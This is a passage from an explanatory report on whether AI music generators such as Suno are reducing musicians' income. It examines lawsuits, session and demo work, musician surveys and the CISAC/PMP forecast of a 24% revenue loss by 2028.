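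Universal is suing DistroKid, a company that delivers about 40% of the world's new releases to streaming services, partly over this problem. It accuses DistroKid of flooding those services with AI "slop" that diverts streams and money from legitimate artists. DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case on 4 December, arguing that it charges a flat fee and so earns nothing extra from more uploads. Universal hasn't said how much it lost, according to *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026). Boles also cites a report by the Streaming Integrity Initiative on 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to its charts in early 2026, 90.4% of which came from Suno.

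### Are session musicians losing work?

The most specific reports are about demos, the rough recordings that songwriters use to interest an artist in a song. Session players who used to record them are getting fewer and fewer jobs, according to a Rolling Stone investigation summarised by The Decoder. In one case, a star texted a songwriter asking for songs. The songwriter put lyrics and chords into an AI tool and sent back a polished demo almost immediately, which the star wanted to record. The musicians who would have played on the demo lost a day's pay, though the songwriter may earn royalties from the song for years.

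In Lefsetz Letter's *Suno Demos* (2026), the Nashville guitarist Kenny Greenberg describes a studio session with the country singer Kenny Chesney, who wanted the sound of one instrument on a Suno demo replicated exactly. Greenberg still had a job because Chesney wanted people to play on the finished record. If this pattern is common, AI is hurting newer and less established players first.

Suno has advertised Suno Studio as eliminating "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts", according to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*. This is good evidence that Suno is selling a substitute for these musicians, but some of its customers could never have afforded a session musician, so their use of the software doesn't replace paid work.

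A case from Ohio shows how hard it is to count jobs lost to AI-generated music. WYSU (2026) reports that Chrishonna Greene, a therapist, made a podcast theme song with Suno, then gave it to the composer Eriq Troi to remake in the studio. Without Suno, Greene might have hired Troi to write the whole theme, or hired no one.

### What the surveys measure

The large British surveys mostly asked musicians what they expect. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, surveyed more than 2,600 of its members. Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) reports that 76% said AI could harm their livelihoods. In PRS for Music's *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*, 79% were worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points from 2023. Neither figure shows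 that anyone's income has fallen.

The Independent Society of Musicians (ISM) found that 73% of the musicians it surveyed thought unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living. The result appears in *Brave New World?*, a joint report with organisations for other creative workers. In the same report, nearly a third of illustrators said they had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, and 58% of photographers said AI had affected their work. But The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* gives no figure for work lost by musicians. According to The Stage, the organisations ran their surveys separately between 2023 and 2025, so the results for different professions aren't strictly comparable.

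The ISM has invited all musicians and industry members to take an AI survey, which The Unsigned Guide advertised, but it isn't clear whether the 73% comes from that survey. People who have lost work are more likely to answer an open survey about losing it, and such a survey misses people who have already left the profession. It can show that losses happen and which jobs they affect, but it can't give a reliable rate for the whole profession.

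Even honest respondents may not know why their income fell. A composer whose client admits to using Suno for a jingle knows they lost that job to AI, but a guitarist who gets fewer calls could be losing work to AI, software instruments or smaller recording budgets.

Payment records would be better evidence. Researchers could use the AFM's session reports and the Special Payments Fund's wage records to compare the same players' earnings before and after Suno became popular. Neither organisation appears to have published such a comparison, and it would miss non-union work, which probably includes many demos.

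### Production music and advertising

Composers of production music, the ready-made tracks that companies license for television, advertisements and online videos, may be more exposed than players on major-label albums. Their customers often need something suitable and cheap, and don't care who made it. Sources told Rolling Stone that the market for this music was practically "toast".

A 2026 survey by Berklee, the Boston music college, suggests it is too early to conclude that AI-generated music is reducing musicians' income, at least from online video. Berklee asked roughly 1,000 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors where they get music for video. Of these, 19% named generative AI, well behind sounds saved from TikTok and Instagram (45.5%) and YouTube's audio library (41.4%). Respondents could name several sources, so the 19% isn't a market share. YouTube's library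 is also free, so a creator who generates a track instead of using one from it doesn't deprive a composer of a licence fee. The survey provides much less evidence about television and advertising, where the fees are larger.

### The forecast of a 24% loss

The figure that campaigners and companies quote most often is a forecast that 24% of music creators' revenue, or about €4 billion, will be at risk in 2028. It comes from *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy.

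The 24% loss is relative to what creators would earn in 2028 without generative AI. PMP expected that revenue to grow from about €10 billion in 2023 to about €16 billion. Losing €4 billion would leave about €12 billion, about a fifth more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation.

PMP calculated the loss in each part of the market by multiplying expected revenue by a "cannibalisation rate", the share it thought AI-generated music would replace. It used 30% for digital income and about 22% for television, radio and background music in places like shops. These rates came from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts in 2024, not from observed losses. Many of those people had an interest in stronger copyright rules, although they knew the market well.

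The forecast also leaves out most of the people in the AFM's lawsuit. PMP counted only money that collecting societies gather for songwriters, composers and publishers, so the forecast excludes income such as a drummer's session fees. PMP also assumed "current conditions", which in 2024 meant almost no licensing income from AI companies.

PMP's early predictions for streaming look too high. It expected AI-generated music to bring in about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 and about a fifth in 2028. In 2026, Deezer puts AI-generated music at no more than 3% of its streams, most of which probably earned nothing, and Apple's figure is below 0.5%. PMP also thought AI-generated tracks would spread mainly through mood playlists, a route that Deezer has closed. The 2028 forecast could still be right, because these two services aren't the whole market and PMP expected most of the growth after 2025.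 Its prediction that AI will supply about 60% of the production-music market by 2028 is harder to check, because there don't appear to be any current sales figures.

Deezer took part in the study and still quotes its result as "nearly 25%" in the same announcements that describe AI's effect on its own royalties as minimal. Both statements can be true, since the study's figure is for 2028 and the other statement describes Deezer's royalties now.

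### Is AI bringing musicians any money?

Many musicians use AI in their own work. Moises, which sells AI music software, surveyed 1,525 musicians with the research firm Water & Music. In Moises' *Professional Musicians Lead AI Adoption* (2026), 78% of professionals said they had used AI for music-related work in the past year. Among the 1,021 respondents who had used AI, 40% said it had helped them learn more songs and 20% said it had cut their studio costs. Those savings help the musicians who pay for studio work, but they can also reduce the income of engineers and session players.

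Using AI also doesn't necessarily mean using a song generator. In a survey by the music-software company Muse Group, 70% of musicians accepted AI for cleaning up audio but only 32% for finishing a song automatically. Songwriter Tiffany Red told Planet Money that she doesn't know any good songwriter who fears losing their job to AI, and her own complaint is about payment.

Income from recorded music is still growing. Spotify's payouts rose by more than 10% in 2025, while other sources of recorded-music income grew by about 4%, TechSpot reports. AI-generated music hasn't caused a general collapse in income, but the total could have grown faster without it, and not all musicians benefit from the growth. *Louder & Clearer 2026*, infinitecatalog's independent analysis of Spotify's figures, found that the average payout fell by $1,377 between 2022 and 2025, or about 12% after inflation, even though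 the royalty pool grew by $2 billion. One reason was that more artists were sharing the pool, which could have happened without AI-generated music.

The labels expect "creation-based" revenue from services like Suno to add to what streaming pays, and it could well do so if Suno's subscribers keep paying for Spotify. PMP, however, forecast that AI would add €1.4 billion to the streaming market in 2028 while replacing about €10 billion of income from human-made music. It made that forecast before Universal and Warner signed their licences, and the labels haven't published enough about the deals for anyone to update it. New income for a label doesn't help session musicians unless the label shares it with them.

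### The missing training fees

Musicians can lose fees for AI training even if they lose no plays or session work. If the law required Suno to pay for the recordings it copied, everyone entitled to a share of that payment has already lost money, including musicians whose careers are going well. But if the copying was fair use, nobody owed them a fee for it.

Licensing payments could be larger than current losses from dilution. At GEMA's asking rate of 30% of net income, songwriters and publishers would get at most $90 million a year from Suno's $300 million in subscription revenue. AI-generated tracks would take $33 million from Spotify's payouts if their share were 0.3%. The comparison is very rough because GEMA may not get its rate and the true share of AI-generated tracks on Spotify is unknown.

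Payment for training might not make up for lost work. The Production Music Association, the trade body for production-music companies, warns in *AI Training Licenses* that standard licences offer minimal compensation and no share of later revenue in return for a perpetual right to train on a whole catalogue. A composer whose library accepted those terms might receive one small payment, then compete for commissions with the service their music helped to train.
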